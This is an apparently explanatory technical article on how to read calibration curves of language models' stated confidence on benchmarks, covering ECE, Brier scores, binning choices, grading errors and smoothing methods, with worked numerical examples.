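# How to read calibration curves of AI models' stated confidence on benchmarks

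## What a calibration curve of stated confidence shows

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, compares how confident a forecaster claims to be with how often the forecaster is right. To draw one for a large language model, researchers give the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and ask it for the probability that each of its answers is correct. This probability is the model's stated confidence, which some papers call verbalized or self-reported confidence. The plot shows stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Stated confidence could help users decide which answers to double-check, provided that answers stated at 90% are right about nine times in ten.

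ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, followed the usual procedure with fifteen models. Each of their 200 multiple-choice questions ended with a request for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 would be the honest figure for a blind guess. They then compared the letter with the correct answer, so that every response counted as 1 or 0. To get from there to a curve, one pools the responses that have the same or similar confidence, works out the share correct in each pool, and plots one point per pool. There is no way round the pooling. A single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome contradicts a stated 80%. A hundred answers stated at 80% can contradict it.

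A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c that it uses,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

The equation means that, among the answers the model gives with confidence c, a share c are correct. All the points then lie on the diagonal, where the share correct equals the stated confidence. The probability is over the questions in one particular test, so a model can satisfy the equation on a trivia quiz but not on a law exam.

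### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only five levels of confidence. This example is invented, but the confidence levels real models state are not much more varied. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that on one of their tests, six chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of sampled responses.

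| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 146 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 154 | 0.77 | +0.03 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 246 | 0.82 | +0.08 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 178 | 0.89 | +0.11 |

The stated confidences add up to 50 + 140 + 160 + 270 + 200 = 820, which over 1,000 answers makes a mean of 0.820. The correct answers add up to 782, an accuracy of 0.782. Write pᵢ for the confidence stated for answer i, yᵢ for its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and N for the number of answers. The mean gap is

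mean gap = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.820 − 0.782 = 0.038

A positive gap means overconfidence on average, here by about four percentage points. But the average lets errors of opposite sign cancel. The levels from 0.8 upward contribute +0.052 to it, and the two lower levels take 0.014 away again. The expected calibration error, or ECE, adds up the same distances without their signs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean confidence in b − accuracy in b|

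The sum runs over the bins b, a bin being a range of stated confidence whose answers form one point on the curve, and n_b is the number of answers in it. In the example each of the five levels can be its own bin, which avoids a choice that most real data force on the researcher and that can change the result. The sum is

0.1 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.066

ECE is never smaller than the size of the mean gap, and the two are equal when all points off the diagonal lie on the same side of it. So if a paper reports a mean gap well below its ECE, the curve must cross the diagonal.

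The third common measure, the Brier score, needs no bins at all. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct answer stated at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. Over the whole table the costs come to 168.4, so the score is 0.168. Lower is better, and a model that said 0.5 every time would get 0.25. The attraction of the score is that honesty minimizes it. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected cost is

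q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² vanishes only when p equals q, and no choice of p affects the other term. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The split also shows that the Brier score measures more than calibration. In the example, the squared distances from the diagonal account for only about 0.005 of the 0.168. The rest comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers at every level, and a perfectly calibrated model with the same mixtures would have it too.

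Stated confidence rises by 0.50 from the lowest level to the highest, while accuracy rises by only 0.31, from 0.58 to 0.89, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. It starts above the diagonal, crosses it between 0.7 and 0.8 (at 0.75 with straight lines between the points), and ends below it. The model is underconfident at stated confidences of 0.5 and 0.7 and overconfident from 0.8 up, a pattern the mean gap of 0.038 does not show.

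### The shapes a curve can take

When the whole curve lies below the diagonal, the model is overconfident at every level. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each one before trying. On the 87 problems that passed their checks, the mean forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only nine (0.103). All five points lie below the diagonal, so the mean gap (0.514) and the ECE (0.513) agree apart from rounding. The curve still rises, because the model solved about 5% of the problems with forecasts in the 0.50s and 38% of those in the 0.80s. Over that range, the curve is roughly as steep as the diagonal but nearly 0.5 below it.

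A curve above the diagonal means the model is underconfident. Michael and colleagues found underconfidence on a set of science questions and on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, where ten of their eleven models had higher accuracy than stated confidence.

A curve can also have the wrong slope. In the worked example it is too flat, because accuracy changes less than stated confidence does. A curve is too steep when accuracy changes more than stated confidence, as it would for a model that is right 40% of the time when it states 0.6 and 95% of the time when it states 0.8. That model would be overconfident at 0.6 and underconfident at 0.8 because its stated confidences are too close together.

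In the extreme case, the curve is horizontal, and the model is right equally often whatever confidence it states. Such a model has no resolution, meaning that its accuracy doesn't differ between levels of confidence, though its mean gap may well be zero. A model that states the same confidence for every answer produces only a single point. As Wang and colleagues point out, its ECE is zero if that confidence equals its overall accuracy, even though the number can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

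Real curves often combine these shapes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a curve for a small model that forecasts events. The curve follows the diagonal closely up to a confidence of 0.5 and then drops below it. Forecasts stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time, and those stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Calling the model "overconfident" would therefore describe only the upper half of the curve.

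### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers use the word confidence for two other quantities as well, and their curves look just the same on the page.

One measure of confidence is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter B, but this is the chance that the model writes B at that point, which need not match the chance that B is correct. Michael and colleagues encountered this difference in models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, that sentence alone biases the probability of the final C, however weak the reasoning before it. Token probabilities generally depend heavily on the surrounding text. In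 *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only what came before it. Across five small open models and four question sets, the mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

The other quantity is agreement among repeated answers. A model's output usually varies from run to run, so one can ask the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, counted answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same and found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated on this measure. Training models to follow instructions broke the calibration, and so did having them reason in writing. Agreement can also mislead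 when a model makes the same mistake every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered each of 48 hard science questions ten times, with a mean agreement of 0.94, but its majority answer was right on 58% of the questions.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) for both Claude Sonnet 5 (0.048 versus 0.144) and DeepSeek Flash (0.029 versus 0.064). Each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

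 The two signals are different measurements in any case, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

### From weather forecasts to language models

The idea comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score for probability forecasts in 1950. Psychologists later asked people how confident they were in their own answers. Michael and colleagues recount that in 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described people as more overconfident on harder tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues studied neural network classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories and attach a probability to each category. They found that the newer classifiers were often badly calibrated.

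In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans taught a language model to express its uncertainty in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking for a number in the prompt could be enough. The confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated was typically better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities. The companies did not release those probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten repeated answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the estimated probabilities. On questions built around popular misconceptions, both were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.350 and 0.445.

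Those findings concern models that newer ones have long since replaced, and the ranking of the signals does not always hold. Kim and Kang found that the better-calibrated signal changed in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set when they read the token probability in a different context.

Recent models give a mixed picture. Michael and colleagues, whose eleven models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Brier scores ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score to expect from blind guessing with an honest 25% on every question. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, calibration errors at first publication were above 80% and accuracy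 was below 10%. The two most accurate models on the current list have errors of 39% and 20%. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give large distances more weight than ECE does, so they are not comparable with the ECE figures above.)

Models of similar strength can also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz on which GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 both got 97.1% right. GPT-5.6-sol's mean stated confidence was 97.9%, which nearly matched its accuracy, while Fable 5's was 89.3%, which made it clearly underconfident. On the open problems of Khaitan and colleagues, however, a model from the same GPT-5.6 generation overestimated its success rate by 51 percentage points. It had to predict its success before attempting the problems, which it had picked because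 it gave itself at least a 50% chance of success.

The invented model with the flat curve raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It may misjudge how often it is right, or its estimates may be sound but not match the numbers it reports. The Weather Channel, for example, has admitted to overstating small chances of rain, so a 5% chance might be reported as 20%. A calibration curve would have included that error, but readers couldn't have told from it that the forecasters knew better. Random variation in the reported numbers would also flatten a curve through regression to the mean, because cases picked for an extreme value on one noisy measure tend to be less extreme on another. A faulty answer key or an unusual choice of questions can move the points even when the model stays the same. A departure from the diagonal may therefore come from the model's self-knowledge, its way of reporting,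 or the test, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

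## Checking how confidence was asked for and answers were graded

The test itself can move points off the diagonal, so a reader has to check the prompt and the grading rule, which many papers print only in an appendix. The prompt determines what the stated confidence refers to, and the grading rule determines which answers count as correct.

### What the stated confidence refers to

In the simplest arrangement, the model gives its own answer and, in the same reply, the probability that this answer is correct, as in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers write the answer themselves and have the model rate it. Michael and colleagues did this in one of their tests, using 2,000 questions with ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false. The vertical axis of such a curve shows how often the researchers supplied a right answer, not how often the model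 is right.

This matters more because models can rate plausible wrong answers nearly as high as correct ones. Kim and Kang wrote an answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. The five small models they tested gave absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question, an average rating of 0.18. But they rated the correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one. The two answers got the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher rating in 22%. The wording of a correct answer had a larger effect. On trivia questions, the models rated the standard form of the answer 0.114 higher than the first alternative form on the list of accepted answers.

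Suppose a model states about 0.8 confidence in each answer researchers supply, whether the answer is right or plausible but wrong. The researchers' mix of right and wrong answers then determines whether the model looks overconfident or underconfident. It looks overconfident by 0.3 if half of the answers are right, and underconfident by 0.2 if all of them are.

When a model is asked for its confidence can matter too. Khaitan and colleagues asked for forecasts before the attempt, so their curve measures confidence in solving a problem, not confidence in a finished answer. Asking just after the answer seems to make little difference, at least for small models that don't reason in writing. When Kim and Kang gave each model its own answer back to rate, 97% of the confidence numbers stayed the same. They also cite Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that a chat model is less confident in an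 answer when the prompt presents it as the user's.

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can ask for a model's confidence in the chosen option only or in every option. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability on every option, rescaled the probabilities if they didn't add up to 1, and plotted the highest. If a model states 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6, the plotted confidence is 0.5. A study that asked only about the chosen option might have plotted 0.8 for the same model. Sums well above 1 are common, at least when a model rates competing answers separately. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that the confidences of Qwen3-14B, an open model, in mutually exclusive answers to a trivia question added up to more than 2 on a third of the questions.

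A reply may also contain two confidences, one in the written reasoning and one at the end, as about 22% of the responses in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 0.5% of these cases for the original model, but in 28% for a version trained only on its final number. For a model like that, the curve depends on which number the researcher's program extracts.

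When a paper compares stated confidence with token probability, a claim that one is better calibrated means little without the full prompt. In Kim and Kang's fixed-answer experiment, the ECEs of the two signals differed by 0.304 on average when token probability was read after the bare question. Reading it after the prompt that had produced the answer changed this difference by 0.287, nearly its whole size, mostly because of the wording of the instruction. Stricter grading changed it by 0.181, excluding one question set on which hardly any answer passed the strict rule. Combining the token probabilities differently changed it by 0.054, and using other estimators of calibration error changed it by at most 0.027.

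### The lowest confidence that makes sense

The probabilities of a question's options add up to 1, so with four options the largest is at least 0.25. With K options it is at least 1/K, or 0.5 for true-or-false questions. A model that always picks the option it assigns the highest probability should therefore rarely state a confidence below 1/K, so an empty left side of the plot does not indicate a problem.

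Points to the left of the minimum suggest that the model isn't using the scale to state the probability that its answer is correct. For example, a model might answer 60% of four-option questions correctly with a stated confidence of 1.0, then pick at random on the rest and state 0 to mark them as guesses. A quarter of the guesses would be right, so its accuracy would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, while its mean confidence would be 0.60. The curve would have a point at a confidence of 0 and an accuracy of 0.25, and the model would look underconfident by ten percentage points even though its stated confidence perfectly separates its guesses from its other answers.

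The prompt can prevent this misunderstanding by stating what confidence corresponds to a random guess, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues' prompt does. But models may then give that number as a stock reply. Some of the benchmark's questions are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models stated 25% confidence on these questions but were right far more often than that. Perhaps the answer options contained clues that the models used but didn't account for in their stated confidence.

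Questions that need a short written answer have no such minimum confidence, because a blind guess is almost never right. About a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam is multiple choice with five or more options, and the rest requires a written answer. A stated confidence of 10% is reasonable for the written answers but too low for a five-option question, where a blind guess is right 20% of the time. When a benchmark mixes formats like this, a separate curve for each format is easier to interpret.

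### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no usable answer or no usable confidence, and researchers have to decide how to treat them. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and would state a confidence of 0.9 every time. In 80 replies the confidence is readable, and 72 of those answers are correct. The other 20 replies hit the length limit after the model gives its answer but before it states its confidence, and eight of those answers are correct. The table shows four ways of treating these 20 replies.

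| Treatment | Points (confidence, share correct) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with more room | (0.90, 0.80) | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| Dropped | (0.90, 0.90) | 0 | 0.090 |
| Scored at chance | (0.90, 0.90) and (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.110 |
| Confidence entered as 1.0 | (0.90, 0.90) and (1.00, 0.40) | 0.12 | 0.192 |

In the first row, which assumes that the extra room changes none of the answers, the model is overconfident by ten points. Dropping the long replies makes it look perfectly calibrated, because it did worse on the questions that led it to write at length. Scoring the long replies at chance means entering a random answer with a confidence of 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues do this so that a model can't improve its score by refusing hard questions. The rule works for the Brier score, where a random answer at 25% adds an average penalty of 0.1875, but not for ECE. Such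 an answer lies on the diagonal by construction, so a model may look better calibrated the more often it refuses.

The last row applies to Humanity's Last Exam, where Phan and colleagues instruct the grading model to enter 100 when a reply states no confidence. Models got most of these questions wrong when the benchmark appeared, so a missing number would usually have counted as the worst possible overconfidence. How much this raised the published calibration errors depends on how many replies lacked a number.

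A genuine refusal contains no answer to recover, so dropping it is defensible if the paper gives the share of questions answered and readers take the curve to describe only those questions. The reason for refusing also matters. Most refusals in the word-lookup part of ffrench-Constant and colleagues' benchmark were about copyright, which has nothing to do with whether the model knew the answer.

Excluding replies or questions can remove most of the data. When Kim and Kang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 instead of a decimal, Llama-3-8B often left out the label before the number, and only 26% of its replies remained. For the base version of another model, 12% remained. Michael and colleagues had 86 of 230 logic questions left after cleaning their data.

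Missing replies are seldom a random sample. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, found that whether a reply was missing depended on things like the model and the subject. Its main result, the fall in a failure rate between two conditions, was 72.9% when missing replies were dropped and 55.5% when they were counted as incorrect. If a paper reports a curve under only one way of handling missing replies, and more than a few percent are missing, the curve's shape could be partly due to that choice.

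### Errors in the grading

Let a be the true accuracy at some level of confidence. Suppose the grader marks a share d of the correct answers wrong and a share g of the wrong answers right. The accuracy on the plot is then

observed accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)g = g + a(1 − d − g)

For a perfectly calibrated model, a equals the stated confidence, so the formula gives the model's apparent curve. This is a straight line from g at 0% confidence to 1 − d at 100%, flatter than the diagonal and crossing it at g/(d + g). Grading errors can therefore make a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident below that point and overconfident above it. If g is zero, the model looks overconfident at every confidence level above zero, with the largest gap at 100%. With a = 0.99 and d = 0.05, the observed accuracy is about 0.94, so a model that correctly states 99% confidence appears overconfident by about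 five percentage points.

The formula can also be solved for the true accuracy: a = (observed accuracy − g)/(1 − d − g). In the invented data set of 1,000 answers, the overall accuracy was 0.782 and the mean gap 0.038. If the grader had marked 5% of the correct answers wrong at every confidence level, the true accuracy would be 0.782/0.95 = 0.823, and the mean gap would vanish. The curve would still be too flat, because accuracy would rise by only 0.33, from 0.61 to 0.94, as stated confidence rises by 0.50, from 0.5 to 1.0. Grading errors alone could explain that slope only if the grader also marked about a quarter of the wrong answers right.

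A program that grades written answers by comparing strings can have error rates well above 5%. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. This lenient rule would pass "Paris, Texas" when the reference answer is "Paris". When they required an exact match instead, average accuracy on three of their question sets fell from 0.493 to 0.387. The stated confidences were the same, so the mean gap rose by 0.106. If the lenient marks are correct, the strict rule marks 22% of right answers wrong (d = 0.22). If the strict marks are correct, the lenient rule marks 17% of wrong answers right (g = 0.17). The true accuracy probably lies between the two, and only checking the answers by hand would settle it.

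The answer key may be wrong as well. Phan and colleagues had experts review samples of Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, but taking 15.4% as d and zero as g gives a rough estimate of the effect. When a calibrated model states 99%, about 84% of its answers would be marked correct (0.99 × 0.846), so it would look overconfident by 15 points. On multiple-choice questions g is slightly above zero, because a wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong key. With five options and evenly spread mistakes, g would be 0.154/4, about 0.04.

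This calculation assumes that wrong keys are equally common among questions a model can and can't answer, which is probably untrue of this benchmark. Phan and colleagues admitted a question only if leading models of the time failed to match its key, with some leeway for lucky guesses on multiple choice, so an easy question could get in because its key was wrong. The share of a model's correct answers that are marked wrong could therefore be well above 15.4%.

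A larger audit supports this suspicion. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. They then ran the same models on the old and new versions of the text-only questions. Where they had changed the question or the key, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, above its 43% on the corrected benchmark as a whole. Dividing each model's old accuracy on the full set by its new one gives a d between 0.16 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These values are probably somewhat too high, because the auditors also repaired unclear questions, and models may have answered the clearer versions better.

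The corrections lowered the calibration error of every model in Zhai and colleagues' comparison by 7 to 10 points on the full set. GPT-5.2 went from 45 to 36 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 40 to 32. Average stated confidence hardly changed, so the improvement came from higher accuracy. The remaining errors still ranged from 32 to 63 points. Some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong answer keys, but those keys would have to mark a great many correct answers as wrong to account for errors of that size.

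## Choosing the bins

The same graded answers can produce different calibration curves, depending on how the researcher groups them into bins, each of which becomes one point on the curve. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three curves look drastically different.

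Those forecasts could take any value from 0 to 1, but language models use far fewer values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions. This rounding makes some binning problems worse, but it also allows a simple solution that doesn't work for continuous scores.

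### Three kinds of bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, usually ten or fifteen. The edges don't depend on the data, so two papers with the same bins are easy to compare. When a model states its confidence in round numbers, however, most bins are nearly empty, and one or two at the top hold almost everything. Answers given with 90, 95 and 100 percent confidence may all be combined into one point, although a calibrated model would get a tenth of the first group wrong and none of the last.

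Equal-count binning sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of the same size, so every point on the curve is based on the same number of answers. In simulations modelled on image classifiers, whose scores are continuous, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) found that equal-count bins estimate the true calibration error more accurately than equal-width bins.

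One can also plot a separate point for each stated confidence value. This follows the definition of calibration most closely, since the definition concerns the answers at a single confidence level c, and it requires no choice of bin edges. It works less well for values that appear rarely. If only three answers have a stated confidence of 0.83, the accuracy plotted at that point can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

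### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.82 confidence, of which 92 are correct, and 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are correct. It is underconfident by 0.10 at 0.82 and overconfident by 0.10 at 0.88. A bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds all 200 answers, with a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 170/200 = 0.85. The two errors cancel, so the point lies on the diagonal and the ECE is 0. If each confidence value had its own bin, the ECE would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

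Merging bins can never have the opposite effect. Let D_b be the sum of pᵢ − yᵢ over the answers in bin b, which is the number of answers times the gap. The bin then contributes |D_b|/N to the ECE. If bins a and b become one, their joint contribution is |D_a + D_b|/N, and

|D_a + D_b| ≤ |D_a| + |D_b|

Merging two bins leaves the ECE unchanged if both err in the same direction or if one of them has no gap. Otherwise the errors partly cancel and the ECE falls. With all the answers in one bin, the ECE equals the size of the mean gap. In the invented data set of 1,000 answers, any binning that keeps equal confidence values together therefore gives an ECE between 0.038 (the mean gap) and 0.066 (the ECE with one bin per value).

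*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved the same result for continuous scores, where it is more troubling. For any set of bins, however narrow, there could be a badly calibrated model whose errors cancel within every bin. For an image classifier, they found that the customary 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but the real error was at least twice that. If a model states only a few distinct values, each value can have its own bin, so errors can't cancel in this way.

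The rule applies only when each finer bin lies entirely inside one coarser bin. This holds when going from ten equal-width bins to twenty, but not from ten to fifteen, which can therefore raise or lower the ECE. On the multiple-choice exam benchmark MMLU, Dai and Wang's ECE for GPT-5.2 rose from 0.082 with ten bins to 0.102 with twenty, and for LLaMA-4-Maverick it rose from 0.115 to 0.145. Such a rise can come from less cancellation within bins or from chance, because the points for bins with fewer answers stray further from the diagonal.

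### Edges and plotting positions

A confidence of exactly 0.90 lies on the edge between two of the usual ten bins. If bins include their lower edge, answers stated at 0.90 go in the top bin with those at 0.95 and 1.00. If bins include their upper edge, answers stated at 0.90 go in the bin below, with those at 0.85. The rule hardly matters for continuous scores, because almost none fall exactly on an edge. But LLaMA-4-Maverick stated 90% confidence on 36% of Dai and Wang's questions, so the rule affects the binning of more than a third of that model's answers.

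In the invented data set, if each of ten bins includes its lower edge, the 300 answers at 0.9 and the 200 at 1.0 fall in the same bin and are plotted as a single point, with a confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.848. If each bin includes its upper edge instead, the five confidence levels each get their own bin. The ECE is 0.066 either way, because the model is overconfident at both 0.9 and 1.0, so merging them doesn't cancel any error.

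With five bins, the answers at 0.8 lie on an edge, and the ECE depends on which bin they join. If they join the answers at 0.9 and 1.0, the ECE stays at 0.066. If they join those at 0.7, the gap of +0.03 at one level cancels the gap of −0.03 at the other, so the merged point lies exactly on the diagonal at 0.75 and the ECE falls to 0.054.

Papers differ on which bin gets a confidence value that falls on an edge. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which tests ways of calibrating language models, uses ten bins that include their upper edges, so 0.90 goes in the lower bin. The ECE formula of Michael and colleagues also includes upper edges, but the caption of their calibration plot describes bins that include lower edges, with a separate bin for 1.0. If both descriptions are accurate, answers at 0.90 are grouped with different answers in the plot than in the ECE.

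Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also put answers in the wrong bin. On a standard computer, 7 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.7. If a program calculates its bin edges this way and each bin includes its lower edge, an answer stated at 0.7 falls into the bin below the intended one, while an answer stated at 0.8 goes into the correct bin. Working in whole percentages avoids the problem.

Researchers also have to choose where to place each point horizontally. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that some use the average confidence in the bin and others use the bin's midpoint. Suppose a model states 0.90 for every answer in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 and gets 90% of them right. At the average confidence, the point is at (0.90, 0.90), on the diagonal. At the midpoint, it is at (0.95, 0.90), which wrongly makes the model look overconfident by 0.05. If 0.90 belongs to the bin from 0.8 to 0.9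 instead, the midpoint is 0.85 and the same answers look underconfident by 0.05.

Plotting bins at their midpoints can also hide errors. A model that always states 1.0 and is right 95% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated, because its answers would be plotted at 0.95, the midpoint of the 0.9–1.0 bin. The usual ECE formula uses the average confidence in each bin instead, so the plot may not match the ECE printed beside it. Points at exact midpoints, such as 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, are a sign that the researcher used this method.

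### Equal-count bins when many answers share a value

Splitting the invented data set into ten equal-count bins would put 100 answers in each, so the 300 answers at 0.9 would fill three bins. Because these answers all have the same confidence, their order in the data file determines which bin each one goes into. The plot then shows three points at the same confidence but at different heights. Shuffling the file changes the heights and sometimes the ECE.

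This gets much worse if a program sorts the answers as pairs of confidence and outcome, which is common. The wrong answers (0) then come before the right ones (1) at each level of confidence. The first of the three bins at 0.9 contains all 54 wrong answers and 46 right ones, so its accuracy is 0.46, while the other two contain only right answers and have an accuracy of 1. The same happens at 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, and the ECE of the whole data set is 0.194 instead of 0.066.

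The program can instead put equal values in the same bin, but then the bins no longer have equal counts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one bin would hold at least 68% of the answers, no matter how many bins the researcher chose.

### Pooling adjacent violators

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins. Their CORP diagram uses isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as confidence rises. The method starts with one point per stated value and merges neighbouring points wherever the accuracy drops. These neighbours are the "adjacent violators". Here is an example with 200 answers:

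| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

1. Going from left to right, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so the first two levels stay as they are.
2. At 0.8 it drops to 0.60. The algorithm pools this level with the one before it, which gives 54 correct out of 80, or 0.675.
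3. That is now below the 0.70 of the first level, so the algorithm pools again and gets 68 out of 100, or 0.68.
4. The last two levels, at 0.80 and 0.90, are each higher than the one before, and the algorithm stops.

The finished diagram is flat at 0.68 between confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, then rises. The flat stretch is in effect a bin, but nobody had to choose its edges, and anyone who repeats the procedure on the same data gets the same diagram. Replacing each stated confidence with the height of the curve also gives the best Brier score possible on these data with a curve that never falls, and the same is true for every other proper scoring rule.

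In the invented data set of 1,000 answers, accuracy rises with each increase in stated confidence, so no values are pooled and the CORP diagram has the same five points as the plot with one point per confidence value.

The method assumes that the model's true accuracy never falls as its stated confidence rises, so it treats any fall in the data as sampling noise. Roelofs and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this of classifiers trained to assign high probability to the correct label, but their argument doesn't cover confidence numbers that a language model writes on request. A language model might use one number as a stock reply, as the stronger models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests seemed to do with 25%. If such a model were right 45% of the time when it stated 25% confidence and 35% of the time when it stated 30%, the algorithm would merge the two levels and hide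 the odd use of 25%. Plotting the share of correct answers at each confidence level before pooling, behind the CORP curve, shows what the pooling removed.

### Kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing needs no bins at all. The height of the curve at a confidence t is an average over all the answers, in which answers stated close to t count most:

accuracy at t = Σ K(t, pᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(t, pᵢ)

K is a bell curve centred on t. Its width σ, called the bandwidth, sets how far the averaging reaches. An answer one bandwidth from t counts 61% as much as an answer at t, and an answer two bandwidths away counts 14% as much.

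Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, turned this idea into a measure of calibration. For each answer they take the difference between outcome and confidence, smooth these differences along the scale, and add up their absolute size:

smECE_σ = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

The smoothing folds back the part of the bell curve that would extend below 0 or above 1. Increasing the bandwidth σ lets more errors cancel, so smECE_σ never rises. Therefore, smECE_σ equals σ at exactly one bandwidth, and this value is the smooth ECE.

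For the 200 answers at 0.82 and 0.88, the smooth ECE is about 0.047. That is between the ECE of 0 from a single bin and the 0.10 from separate points, and it doesn't depend on where a bin edge falls. But the bandwidth is also 0.047, not much less than the 0.06 between the two levels, so their errors still partly cancel.

Smoothing assumes that accuracy changes gradually with stated confidence, so answers at 0.88 help estimate accuracy at 0.90. This is reasonable when confidences spread over the whole scale. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, which can take many values, and drew smoothed curves with a bandwidth of 0.05.

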